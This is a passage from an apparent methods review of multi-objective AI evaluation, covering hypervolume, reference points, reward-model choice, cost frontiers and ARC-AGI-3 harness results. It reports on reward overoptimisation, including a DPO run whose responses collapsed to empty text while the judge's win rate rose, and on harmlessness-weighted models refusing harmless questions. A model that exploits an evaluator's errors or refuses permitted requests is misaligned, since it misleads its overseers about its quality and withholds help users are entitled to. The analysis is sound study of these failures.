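| 1 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.918 | 0.822 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.996 | 0.362 |

When the sample is small, selection mostly picks better responses. As the sample grows, it is more likely to contain at least one response that the evaluator overrates, and selection mostly picks those instead. The evaluator's score rises throughout, so a plot of that score alone would show steady progress.

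Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained small models with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model generates pairs of responses, a judge picks the better of each pair, and training makes the preferred response more likely. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver-7B reward model, responses averaged 206 characters at the start. By step 300, 15 of 16 sampled responses were empty, and from step 500 all 16 were. The model's win rate against its starting version, as judged by the reward model, still rose from 0.50 to above 0.70. Scoring the responses on almost anything else would have revealed the failure.

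Optimisation doesn't always end this way. If an evaluator's score is the true quality plus a constant, every score is wrong, but raising the score still raises quality. Wahi also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that true quality can keep improving, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether optimisation favours the responses that the evaluator scores incorrectly.

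Distance from the starting model is an unreliable guide to how vulnerable a method is. Wahi derives an upper bound on evaluator disagreement that grows with distance, but also gives a counterexample in which distance does not rank methods by vulnerability. A model can move far in a direction where the evaluator is accurate, or change slightly in a way that exploits an evaluator error near the start. RiC's result fits this, since it depended more on the training reward models than did the results of methods that use reinforcement learning to increase the reward.

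### Training again with another evaluator

In some experiments the new evaluator also guides the training, so the results reflect changes in both the models and the scoring. One example is the summarisation result mentioned earlier, in which MAESTRO's frontier shrank to a single point after Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model for summary quality. They don't say outright that they retrained the models, but the nearly identical responses after the change imply it. MAESTRO's original summaries must have differed from each other, because their scores varied widely with the weighting, and re-scoring them could have moved their points together without changing the text.

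They attribute the collapse to reward models that rank responses almost independently, but the rankings were nearly as independent before the replacement. The summary-quality and faithfulness models agreed on 43.6% of pairs before it and 43.8% after, and their rank correlation went from −0.191 to −0.185. A difference this small can't explain why one pair of rewards produced a frontier and the other didn't.

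Other explanations are possible. The agreement figures come from responses by a model trained for neither objective, so they may not hold for the responses that training eventually produces. The new reward may also vary less between summaries, and then the penalty for drifting from the starting model would keep all the versions close together. Scoring both the old and the new summaries with both reward models would show how much of the collapse comes from the text and how much from the scoring.

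The replacement was a DeBERTa reward model that Oh and colleagues also used, as a deliberately weak judge. They compared two ways of choosing which response pairs to label: at random, or by active selection, which looks for prompts where the model is uncertain and pairs with a large difference in implied reward. They measured the win rate against the starting model and the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The judge that labelled the training pairs also decided the win rate. These are the averages for Llama-3.2-3B trained for harmlessness, with accuracy changes in percentage points:

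| Judge | Random: win rate | Random: accuracy change | Active: win rate | Active: accuracy change | Which dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 0.863 | −1.25 | 0.875 | −0.37 | Active |
| DeBERTa | 0.737 | −11.54 | 0.965 | −0.88 | Active |
| Skywork | 0.771 | +0.20 | 0.727 | −0.78 | Random |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.855 | +0.06 | 0.785 | +1.18 | Neither |

So a researcher using only DeBERTa would recommend active selection, while one using only Skywork would recommend random selection. Gemma-2B shows the same pattern with the four judges, but for Qwen3-1.7B neither method dominates with any of them. Each average covers only three runs, and accuracy for random selection with DeBERTa has a standard deviation of 16 points, so chance may account for some of the reversals. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has no consistent advantage. Active selection also took about 20 times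 as long per round of labelling and training.

The same dependence appears outside language models. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that trade predictive performance against fairness between groups. They compared three ways of weighting the training examples: equal weights, weights from a fixed formula, and weights found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the candidates and selects the best. For each of 11 datasets, they tested whether the evolved weights gave a significantly larger hypervolume than both alternatives.

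| Performance metric | Fairness metric | Datasets where evolved weights beat both alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 |
| Accuracy | False negatives | 2 |
| Area under the ROC curve | Demographic parity | 7 |
| Area under the ROC curve | False negatives | 5 |

Demographic parity compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. The false-negative metric measures how far any group's rate of wrongly denied favourable predictions is from the overall rate. With accuracy as the performance metric, the method appears to be an improvement almost always under demographic parity but rarely under the false-negative metric.

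Saini and colleagues suggest that a model can sometimes improve demographic parity by giving worse predictions to every group. This explanation seems incomplete, because a classifier that rejects everyone gets a perfect score on both fairness metrics. The metrics also guided the search for evolved weights, so the results can't show whether the method finds better models for one metric or that metric gives the same models better scores.

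### Are the ends of a frontier less reliable?

Overoptimisation suggests that the ends of a frontier should depend most on the evaluator, because training pushes a single reward hardest there. Suppose a trick raises the harmlessness reward by e without making responses any safer, and lowers the helpfulness reward by c. With weight v on harmlessness, training favours the trick when ve > (1 − v)c, which means

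v > c / (c + e)

If e is 1 and c is 3, the trick increases the total weighted reward only when more than 75% of the weight is on harmlessness. In the middle of the frontier, the loss in helpfulness reward outweighs the gain in harmlessness reward. But a trick that doesn't lower the helpfulness reward increases the total whenever harmlessness has any weight, and one that both reward models overrate can make models worse along the whole frontier. For example, if both overrate long answers, models in the middle are no better protected than those at the ends.

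The refusals in the HH-RLHF test fit the first case, since refusing to discuss yogurt raises the harmlessness reward but lowers helpfulness, and the refusals appeared when most of the weight was on harmlessness. But the damage covered about half of the frontier, and Lee and colleagues report nothing similar at the helpful end or on BeaverTails. The collapses in the DPO experiments show what can happen when a model is optimized for a single judge's preferences, but those experiments included no intermediate weightings for comparison.

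The *ParetoBandit* scores give mixed evidence from models that weren't trained on the judges. The three judges' average scores differ by up to 0.078 for Llama, at the cheap end, but by only 0.037 for Mistral, in the middle, and 0.036 for Gemini, at the expensive end. Llama's range may be wider only because its scores are further from the top of the scale.

A fair test must also allow for models at the ends of the frontier moving further on the training reward than those in the middle. Suppose two evaluators' scores on the starting model's responses are linearly related with a correlation of 0.7, and each score is measured in standard deviations. If training simply favours responses that the first evaluator scores higher, a model at the end that gains 2 on that evaluator should gain about 1.4 on the second, a shortfall of 0.6. A model in the middle that gains 1 should gain about 0.7, a shortfall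 of only 0.3, even though the evaluators are related in the same way for both models.

Comparing the share of each gain that carries over to the held-out evaluator would be more informative. If 70% carries over in the middle of the frontier and 30% at one end, training has probably exploited the training evaluator more at that end. If 70% carries over everywhere, the evaluators disagree more at the ends only because the gains there are larger.

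## How research papers report trained families

Measuring how much of a gain carries over to a new evaluator requires the score of each setting, which only some papers publish. The eight papers in this section, from 2025 and 2026, train models for several objectives and compare the results with other methods. They are a convenience sample, so they can show which practices exist but not how common they are.

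Five of the papers concern generative models. One is the MAESTRO study by Lee and colleagues. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model Mistral-7B with P-GAPO, which scales the training signals for helpfulness and harmlessness to equal length before weighting them. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves a population of small add-on modules for a version of the same model, mutating and recombining them and favouring the undominated ones. *APEX* (2026) covers an image generator trained on four rewards whose weights change during training. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) describes training one balanced model instead of a family, so the tables below leave it out.

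The other three papers come from neighbouring fields. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) presents MOSEL, a single network that takes preference weights as input and trades accuracy against fairness, or one task against another. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated humanoid robot to walk in a style that depends on five weights. *BEAVER* (Liu, Umenberger and Chen, 2025) presents a benchmark for controllers that trade comfort against energy cost in buildings.

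| Paper | Objectives | Settings measured | Summary scores | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Harmlessness, helpfulness, humour; summary quality, faithfulness | 11 for two objectives, 13 for three | Hypervolume, average weighted score, minimum return, preference gap | Worst result of any method, minus a tenth of the range |
| Li and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 4 | None for families, only a plot | None |
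| Guo and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty | Population of 32, archive of about 187 | Hypervolume and three diversity measures | Not in main text |
| *APEX* | Legible text, human preference, image quality, aesthetics | 1 final model, or 10 checkpoints | Hypervolume | Base model's scores, or early-training scores |
| Celik and colleagues | Accuracy and fairness; accuracy on several tasks | 25 for fairness | Relative hypervolume, number of undominated settings | Worst observed value on each objective |
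| Huang and colleagues | Energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width, smoothness | 50 | Hypervolume, expected utility, measures of steering | Not in main text |
| Liu and colleagues | Comfort, energy cost | Not in main text | Hypervolume, expected utility, sparsity | Not in main text |

The second table covers evaluators and repeated runs.

| Paper | Evaluator | Also the training reward? | Training runs | Other checks |
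|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Reward models and classifiers | Yes | 5 | Held-out reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness |
| Li and colleagues | Two reward models | Yes | Not in main text | GPT-4o, for single models only |
| Guo and colleagues | Reward model, safety classifier, factual questions | Yes | 30 | GPT-4 on one benchmark; manual reading of 100 responses |
| *APEX* | Text-recognition score and three scoring models | Yes | 1 | Example images |
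| Celik and colleagues | Error rates and a fairness gap, from known labels | Smoothed versions | 5 | None needed for the labels |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulator's rewards | Yes | 3 | How often the robot falls |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulator's rewards | Yes | 5 | Five altered buildings, five other climates |

None of the main texts in the tables reports ratings from a human panel.

### Reference points in use

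Celik and colleagues set the reference point at the worst results in the study, and Lee and colleagues do the same but add a margin. With either method, a weak baseline can move the reference point and change the ranking. Other papers set the reference point at zero, as *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* does for accuracies.

Judging by the tables in *BEAVER*, Liu and colleagues also seem to have measured hypervolume from a point near zero. In the first test building, the average utility is about 9,340 and the hypervolume is 93.5 million, roughly 9,700 × 9,700. Two families measured from that far away share almost all their hypervolume. Training on one building gives 93.5 million and training on a mixture of buildings gives 93.8 million, a difference of 0.3%. Sparsity, which rises with the gaps between neighbouring solutions, is 2.6 times as high for the mixture,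 although it varies a lot between runs.

*APEX* computes hypervolume in three ways, using two reference points. The main comparison uses the base model's scores as the reference point and includes only one final model per method. The second uses scores from early training and pools ten checkpoints from each run. The third, which tests which parts of the method matter, keeps the early-training reference point but uses scores from training batches, averaged over 50 steps at a time. According to the paper, the first reference point makes gains over the base model easy to read, and the second keeps large early improvements from inflating the results.

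The method's lead over equal fixed weights is 10.9-fold in the first configuration and 3.2-fold in the second, but both the reference point and the set of models changed between them. The published scores make it possible to change only the reference point. With one model per method, hypervolume is the product of that model's four gains over the reference:

| Reference point | APEX | Equal fixed weights | Ratio |
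|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0000449 | 0.0000041 | 10.9 |
| Early training | 0.00089 | 0.00038 | 2.3 |
| Zero | 0.385 | 0.358 | 1.08 |

Most of the 10.9 ratio comes from small denominators. On the rescaled aesthetics score, the fixed-weight model gained 0.012 over the base model and the APEX model gained 0.053, which alone multiplies the ratio by 4.4. The ranking of models can also change with the point from which hypervolume is measured. A model trained only on human preference has 2.7 times the hypervolume of the fixed-weight model when measured from the base model, but 13% less when measured from zero.

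The paper mistakenly describes the 10.9-fold lead as "Pareto dominance". The fixed-weight model renders text more accurately (0.88 versus 0.83), so neither model dominates the other. The method's higher scores on the other three objectives are better evidence for it, and readers can compare those scores without a reference point.

### The number of settings and their weights

As the earlier example of a straight frontier from (0, 1) to (1, 0) showed, a denser sweep raises hypervolume even if the model stays the same. For n evenly spaced settings on that line, ends included, the hypervolume from (0, 0) is

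HV = 1/2 − 1/(2(n − 1))

Measuring a method at fewer settings can hide a real advantage. Suppose method P can reach scores 5% higher than method Q at every tradeoff. If researchers measure P at five settings and Q at eleven, P's hypervolume is 0.41 and Q's is 0.45. With eleven settings each, P's is 0.50 and Q's is 0.45. To match Q's hypervolume with only five settings, P's scores would have to be almost 10% higher than Q's.

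The number of settings needed to keep the same spacing between weights grows quickly with the number of objectives. A spacing of 0.1 takes 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Lee and colleagues use 13 settings for three objectives and Huang and colleagues use 50 for five, so both sample the weights much more sparsely than 11 settings do for two objectives.

Celik and colleagues give MOSEL and its closest rival, COSMOS, the same 25 weightings in the fairness tests. Most rivals in the multi-task tests don't accept preference weights, so MOSEL and COSMOS each contribute a front, while PCGrad contributes five separately trained models and the rest contribute one model each. Celik and colleagues conclude that MOSEL gets closest to the ideal point, where every task has its best achievable score. But MOSEL's closest result is picked from many settings, which gives it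 more chances than a rival with a single model. Fixing one weighting in advance, or choosing it on validation data, would make the comparison fairer.

The number of points may also explain part of the result in *EvoPref*. Of its two multi-objective rivals, MOEA/D uses 32 weightings and SMS-EMOA uses 32 models. EvoPref has a population of 32 and also keeps an archive of the best model found in each region of score space, about 187 models on average. Its hypervolume is 0.84, compared with 0.80 for MOEA/D and 0.82 for SMS-EMOA, but *EvoPref* doesn't specify in its main text whether the 0.84 covers the archive or only the population. Without the archive, EvoPref's hypervolume falls to 0.792, below both rivals. The archive also supplies parents for new models, so removing it could make the search worse as well as reduce the number of points. Hypervolume also rises from 0.804 to 0.849 and 0.860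 as the population grows from 8 to 32 and 64, but changing the population size also changes the search.

Two methods can use the same grid of weights and still produce different tradeoffs. Multi-objective RLHF applies the weights to the rewards, while P-GAPO applies them to training signals rescaled to equal length. If the helpfulness signal is twice as long as the harmlessness signal before rescaling, equal weights in P-GAPO train the model in the same direction as weights of 1/3 on helpfulness and 2/3 on harmlessness in multi-objective RLHF. Comparing the methods weight by weight would then mistake a different tradeoff for a better model, so comparing the whole sets of models is safer.

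The choice of weights also affects the claim by Li and colleagues that P-GAPO's frontier completely dominates that of Rewarded Soups. They tested helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At 0 and 1, Rewarded Soups returns its two experts, each trained on a single reward. In the paper's comparison of single models, one expert has the highest helpfulness score (9.52) and the other has the highest harmlessness score (13.05) on the same test set. To dominate the full family, P-GAPO would have to match each expert on the reward it was trained on, which seems unlikely while optimizing both objectives.

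Testing a single weighting gives little information about a family. For example, a paper by He and Maghsudi plots the rewards of their balanced model, PAMA, against those of multi-objective RLHF with a fixed weighted sum. When GPT-2 is trained to write long, positive film reviews, PAMA scores higher on both rewards across eight trials. This is good evidence against that weighted sum, but other weights could produce a model that PAMA doesn't dominate.

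### Dominated settings

Removing dominated settings makes a plot tidier but hides how many users would get a poor result. Celik and colleagues remove them and report how many settings remain. On FairFace, a dataset of photographs of faces, an average of only 2 of COSMOS's 25 settings are undominated on test error and fairness, while MOSEL's two versions keep about 11. A plot of only the undominated points would show a short frontier for COSMOS and omit the 23 settings that gave dominated results.

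A family with more undominated settings isn't necessarily better. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, MOSEL has about 14 undominated settings on the test measures, and the baseline, which adjusts an ordinary classifier's thresholds for each group, has about 6. But the baseline has the higher hypervolume, 0.645 compared with at most 0.568 for MOSEL.

Lee and colleagues keep the dominated settings in their plot for Reddit summaries. The plot shows that many of the weightings requested from MAESTRO give results that another weighting beats, so users who prefer one of those weightings would do better to request a different one.

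### Tuning, compute and repeated runs

Authors usually know their own method best, so a baseline can lose because they tuned it less carefully. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea and up to 18 combinations of settings for MO-ODPO, and chose among them using data separate from the final test set. MAESTRO shares its main training settings with the two soup methods. Lee and colleagues ran Bone Soups without its extrapolation step because the released code tunes that step on data that overlap the training set. Omitting the step makes the comparison cleaner but may leave Bone Soups weaker than its developers intended.

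Guo and colleagues tuned EvoPref in preliminary tests on validation data but used the same learning rate for all four gradient-based baselines. They acknowledge that well-tuned gradient methods might produce a competitive single model sooner.

A comparison can also be uneven when every method gets the same compute. Guo and colleagues give each method 48 GPU hours. A gradient method such as ORPO uses them to train one model, while EvoPref returns more than a hundred. EvoPref covers 82.5% of 50 groups of prompts, and ORPO covers 70.0%. If a group counts as covered when any model in the set handles it well, a larger set has an advantage regardless of how good the training method is. A more even comparison would use the same 48 hours to train several ORPO models with different tradeoffs.

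Lee and colleagues compare methods that used different amounts of compute. Each separate run for a single weighting took about 9.3 GPU hours on average, slightly more than training the whole MAESTRO family. The unequal compute strengthens their result because the winning method used the least.

Repeated runs take a lot of compute. If each of the eight methods in Guo and colleagues' main comparison used its full budget in all 30 runs, the total was 11,520 GPU hours. *APEX* reports one run per method, which it describes as standard practice, so readers can't tell how much the four scores vary between runs. Lee and colleagues leave separate training for each weighting out of their tables of averages, so a plot is the only main-text evidence that MAESTRO matches or exceeds it.

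Papers that publish only a plot also make it harder for readers to try another summary. Li and colleagues show P-GAPO's frontier only as a plot, so readers have to estimate coordinates from the figure to calculate its hypervolume or expected utility. A small table listing each run's settings and scores would solve this with almost no extra effort.

### Reasons for testing on the training rewards

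Li and colleagues use the same reward models for training and testing, and say that this keeps the evaluation consistent and comparable. This is a sound way to test which of two methods better maximises the same rewards, because a different evaluator would mix the quality of the method with the quality of the rewards. But it doesn't show that the models are more helpful and harmless, since a method can raise a reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. RiC's poor results under held-out reward models show how much this can matter.

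Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare some of their single models with the starting model, on 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. Two versions of their method had nearly the same average reward-model score on the HH-RLHF test set, 11.19 and 11.23, but GPT-4o clearly favoured the one that scored 11.19. The prompts changed along with the evaluator, so the change of judge may not be the only cause of this difference. GPT-4o did not evaluate the P-GAPO family, so that family's frontier is based entirely on the training rewards.

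Guo and colleagues use some evaluators that also guided their search and some that did not. GPT-4, which scores one of their benchmarks, played no part in training. But the classifier Llama Guard scored harmlessness during the search and also rated 93.8% of responses safe for the adapter they selected for safety. The honesty test overlaps less with the search, which used 100 of its 817 questions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scores capture alignment imperfectly, and say that human evaluation was beyond the study's scope.

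Fairness researchers can check models against known labels, and the results can differ greatly from those on the training losses. Celik and colleagues train on smooth stand-ins for error and unfairness because the real measures are unsuitable for gradient training. On COMPAS, the threshold-adjusting baseline has the lowest hypervolume of four methods on the training losses (0.881) but the highest on test error and measured unfairness (0.645). Both the data and the measures changed, so the reversal could come from overfitting, the stand-ins, or both.

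The obvious reason to avoid human ratings is the time they take. In the P-GAPO comparison, three methods with four settings each give 12 models, and each model answers about 8,210 prompts, for a total of about 98,520 responses. Giving each response two ratings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, would take almost 3,300 hours at a minute per rating. Rating a sample of 100 responses from each model would take only 40 hours and could detect large errors in the reward models, though not small differences between neighbouring settings.

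### Shared toolkits

Shared software removes some of these differences in optimisation and reinforcement learning. Pymoo, a Python library for multi-objective optimisation, supplies standard test problems, common algorithms, and code for hypervolume, GD, IGD and their modified versions. MO-Gymnasium supplies simulated environments that return a separate reward for each objective through a common interface. Its companion library, MORL-Baselines, adds training algorithms and evaluation code. Teams that use the same environment and evaluation code therefore have the same objectives and calculate each indicator the same way.

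Researchers still have to choose the reference point, the weights and the training budget. Software conventions can also cause errors. For example, Pymoo treats smaller values as better, so a researcher who wants to maximise scores has to reverse the signs of the scores and the reference point.

*BEAVER* adds a shared test for building controllers, with built-in measures of hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity. Liu and colleagues vary the insulation and the climate to test whether a controller still works in buildings it wasn't trained for. In one of five altered buildings, hypervolume falls to 84.9 million, compared with 92.7 to 97.6 million in the other four. They treat this as a sign of limited generalisation, but that building may be harder to heat or cool well, in which case even the best possible controller would score lower there. Training a controller on that building and comparing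 its score with the original controller's would distinguish the two explanations.

A method's ranking can also depend on the toolkit. Huang and colleagues tested when to combine the objectives during training, using two separately developed toolkits for humanoid control. In ProtoMotions, combining the rewards at the start gave a hypervolume of 0.316, about three times that of the later alternatives. In MimicKit, it gave the lowest hypervolume, 0.238, compared with 0.290 and 0.298 for the later alternatives. The walking tasks and reward processing also differed, and Huang and colleagues say their experiments don't isolate the cause.

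Researchers working on language-model alignment can use shared training code and data. Lee and colleagues build on TRL, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, as do He and Maghsudi, and three of the papers use the HH-RLHF dataset. But Lee and colleagues still had to reimplement Panacea and MO-ODPO because neither had code they could run in their setting.

The larger gap is in the objectives. Lee and colleagues score helpfulness with a reward model based on GPT-2, Li and colleagues with one based on LLaMA-7B, and Guo and colleagues with the DeBERTa model that Oh and colleagues deliberately chose as a weak judge, so an improvement of 0.5 in "helpfulness" means something different in each paper. In a simulator, the reward defines the objective, and a benchmark can include it in the software. Helpfulness has no such definition. If everyone adopted one reward model,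 methods would probably start to exploit its errors. A shared benchmark for alignment would need held-out evaluators and some human labels, which cost more to maintain than a simulator.

Li and colleagues note that no widely used method tests whether a language model's responses match the weights a user requested. Huang and colleagues' measures for robots need only scores at several weightings, so researchers could apply them to language models. One of these measures, selectivity, is the average change in an objective as its weight rises, divided by the average size of the changes in the other objectives. Huang and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign that a weight mostly affects its own objective.

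This interpretation of selectivity works better for loosely related qualities, such as arm swing and step width, than for conflicting ones, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If every user gets their favourite member of family A, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 raises helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers harmlessness from 0.9 to 0.2. Selectivity is then exactly 1, even though the family follows every request perfectly.

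## How public comparisons report quality against cost

A buyer choosing among commercial models cannot specify preference weights and get a model to match. The models come from different companies, and nobody trained them as a set to cover a range of tradeoffs. For the buyer, the frontier is mainly useful for ruling out dominated models.

### Price, tokens, time and energy

The cost of a request to a commercial model is usually

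cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The software developer Simon Willison gives the launch prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A task with 20,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens would therefore cost $0.20 + $0.40 = $0.60.

If OpenAI halved both prices, the task would cost $0.30 and the answers would stay the same. A slightly less accurate rival that costs $0.45 would then drop off the frontier, so a cost plot needs a date. A new release can also be cheaper because it uses fewer tokens, as OpenAI claims for its latest models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but then the answers change too.

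Average costs also depend on the tasks. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra costs $4 per task on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models. A buyer with shorter tasks would pay less, and the ratio between two models' costs could also change if one writes much longer answers.

Counting tokens instead of dollars keeps price changes out of the comparison. This works well for comparing settings of one model but less well across models, because a token from a large model usually costs more than one from a small model, and models divide text into tokens differently.

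Time can be an objective too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations. On these figures, Astra dominates Sol on quality and time, but if Sol is cheaper, adding price as an objective puts Sol back on the frontier.

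Comparisons between models and people depend heavily on how cost is defined. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, gives two figures for the cost of human testers. The foundation paid them $115 per 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. The electricity to run a 20-watt brain for the same session would cost about 0.6 cents, roughly 19,000 times less than the $115 fee.

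### Splitting requests between models

Suppose three models cost $0.01, $0.10 and $1 per request and answer 50%, 60% and 90% of questions correctly. A company that splits its requests at random between two models can get any combination of average cost and accuracy on the straight line between them. For example, sending a third of requests to the $1 model and the rest to the $0.10 model gives an average cost of $0.40 and an accuracy of 70%.

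A fourth model that costs $0.40 and gets 65% right would be on the frontier, because no other model is both as cheap and as accurate. But the mixture costs the same and is more accurate, so a company that cares only about its monthly bill and its total number of correct answers can ignore the fourth model. For that company, the right frontier is the upper edge of the convex hull.

The slope of each segment of the hull is the price of one more correct answer. Moving from the $0.01 model to the $0.10 model costs $0.09 more per request and gets 10 more answers right per hundred, or $0.90 per extra correct answer. Moving from the $0.10 model to the $1 model costs $3 per extra correct answer. A company that values a correct answer at $2 should therefore use the $0.10 model for every request.

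The hull is the wrong frontier for a buyer who needs one model. A hospital might have to approve each model separately, and a user might need the same behaviour every day. The mixture also fails a buyer who can spend at most $0.50 on any request, because a third of its requests cost more. If that buyer also needs at least 65% accuracy, the only choice is the fourth model, which the hull leaves out.

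### Logarithmic cost axes

Model prices vary so much that a linear cost axis squeezes the cheap models together. In Taberner-Miller's pool of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro costs about 500 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral Large is 3% of the way from Llama to Gemini on a linear axis, but 47% of the way on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in cost takes up the same width. Quality that rises sharply and then levels off on a linear axis rises more steadily on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic axis also keeps very cheap systems visible, such as the competition entry in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that scored 24% on the ARC-AGI-2 test at $0.20 per task.

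Taking logarithms preserves the order of the costs, so the same models are on the frontier, but it changes which ones appear to lie on the hull. The models at $0.01, $0.10 and $1 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. A straight line between the outer two is at 70% when the cost is $0.10, so the $0.10 model, at 60%, looks like poor value. But a mixture of the outer two that costs $0.10 on average can send only 9% of requests to the $1 model, and it gets 54% right, which is worse than the $0.10 model.

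On a logarithmic cost axis, the results of mixing two models always fall on a curve below the straight line between them, provided the more expensive model is the better one. To judge mixtures, it is best to calculate the hull in dollars and then draw it on whichever axis is easiest to read. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots score against cost per task, a line joins one model's results at different reasoning levels, so it is neither a frontier nor a hull.

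### Summarising a router's curve

Random splitting doesn't use the content of the question, so a router that predicts which questions need the expensive model can do better than the hull. Suppose we have only the $0.01 and $1 models, and the expensive one correctly answers every question the cheap one does, plus another 40% of all questions. A perfect router would send it only that 40%. The average cost would be $0.406 and the accuracy 90%, compared with 66% for random splitting at the same cost.

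Developers can usually adjust how readily a router pays for the expensive model, so its results form a curve q(c) of quality against cost. One way to reduce the curve to a number is to average its height over a range of costs:

average quality = (1 / (c_max − c_min)) × ∫ q(c) dc

For costs from $0.01 to $1, random splitting has an average quality of 0.70 and the perfect router 0.82. This average is the curve's hypervolume, measured from a reference point at zero quality and the upper cost limit c_max, divided by the width of the cost range. The choice of c_max therefore affects the average, as the choice of reference point affects any hypervolume. If the pool gains a model that costs $10 and gets 91% right, and both methods split requests at random above $1, the averages become 0.885 and 0.897. The perfect router's lead shrinks from 0.12 to 0.01 because 90% of the new range lies above $1,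 where the two methods perform the same.

Averaging over dollars also gives little weight to low costs. Costs between $0.10 and $1 make up 91% of the original range in dollars but half of it on a logarithmic scale, so a router that does well at low budgets can trail on the dollar average but lead on the logarithmic one.

Guan and colleagues compare whole curves of accuracy against average token budget. For each budget, they calculated the best accuracy an ideal method could reach by choosing between full reasoning and none on each question, by setting a token cap for each question, or by choosing where to stop each chain of reasoning. At every budget, stopping points did at least as well as caps, and caps did at least as well as the all-or-nothing choice. This order was guaranteed, because a cap can be zero or the full length, and setting a cap is one way to choose stopping points. The informative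 results are the sizes of the gaps between the curves and how far existing methods fall below them.

### One model in two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. A harness, the software around the model, passes it the state of the game and decides what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize uses two. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features, which preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize published these results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026:

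| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard ($1,000s) | Cost, adapter ($1,000s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Every adapter result dominates every standard result, although all 12 come from the same model. Within the standard harness, the "max" effort level dominates the other five. Within the adapter, only "max" and "high" are undominated. "Max" cost the least in both setups, even though more reasoning usually costs more. This may be because a model that works out a game's rules early wastes fewer moves.

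A note on the leaderboard limits it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Taken literally, that would exclude all 12 results. A cost limit hides the expensive end of the frontier, where the highest scores usually are. It can't change which of the remaining systems are on the frontier, because a more expensive system never dominates a cheaper one.

The later GPT-6.2 Astra has an even better headline result, 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per release without the setup or cost. Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Faisal also gives standard-harness scores for two rivals. Claude Fable 5.2's listed score is well above its standard-harness score, so it presumably comes from an adapter run too.

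| Model | Listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable by 2.3 points in the first column and trails it by 10.9 in the second. Comparing Astra's adapter score with Fable's standard score would give Astra an 18.8-point lead, mostly because of the different setups. Each point on a cost plot therefore represents a model with a particular harness and reasoning level, and its label should include all three.

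OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's own tests with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize defended a standard harness without provider-specific settings as the fair way to compare models.

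ARC Prize now reports both setups, which seems right because they suit different buyers. The adapter result is more relevant to a company that will use OpenAI's interface and features. A company whose software has to work with any provider's models may get results closer to the standard setup's.

### Fifteen harnesses and their hypervolumes

If the harness matters this much, developers can optimise it too. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly rewrite the Python code that builds a model's prompts, calls the model and reads its answers. The agent could read earlier versions of the code, their scores and full logs of what had happened on each example. The search kept a new version only if it raised

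R = accuracy + safety − λ × tokens

with λ set so that saving 1,000 tokens counted as much as one percentage point of accuracy.

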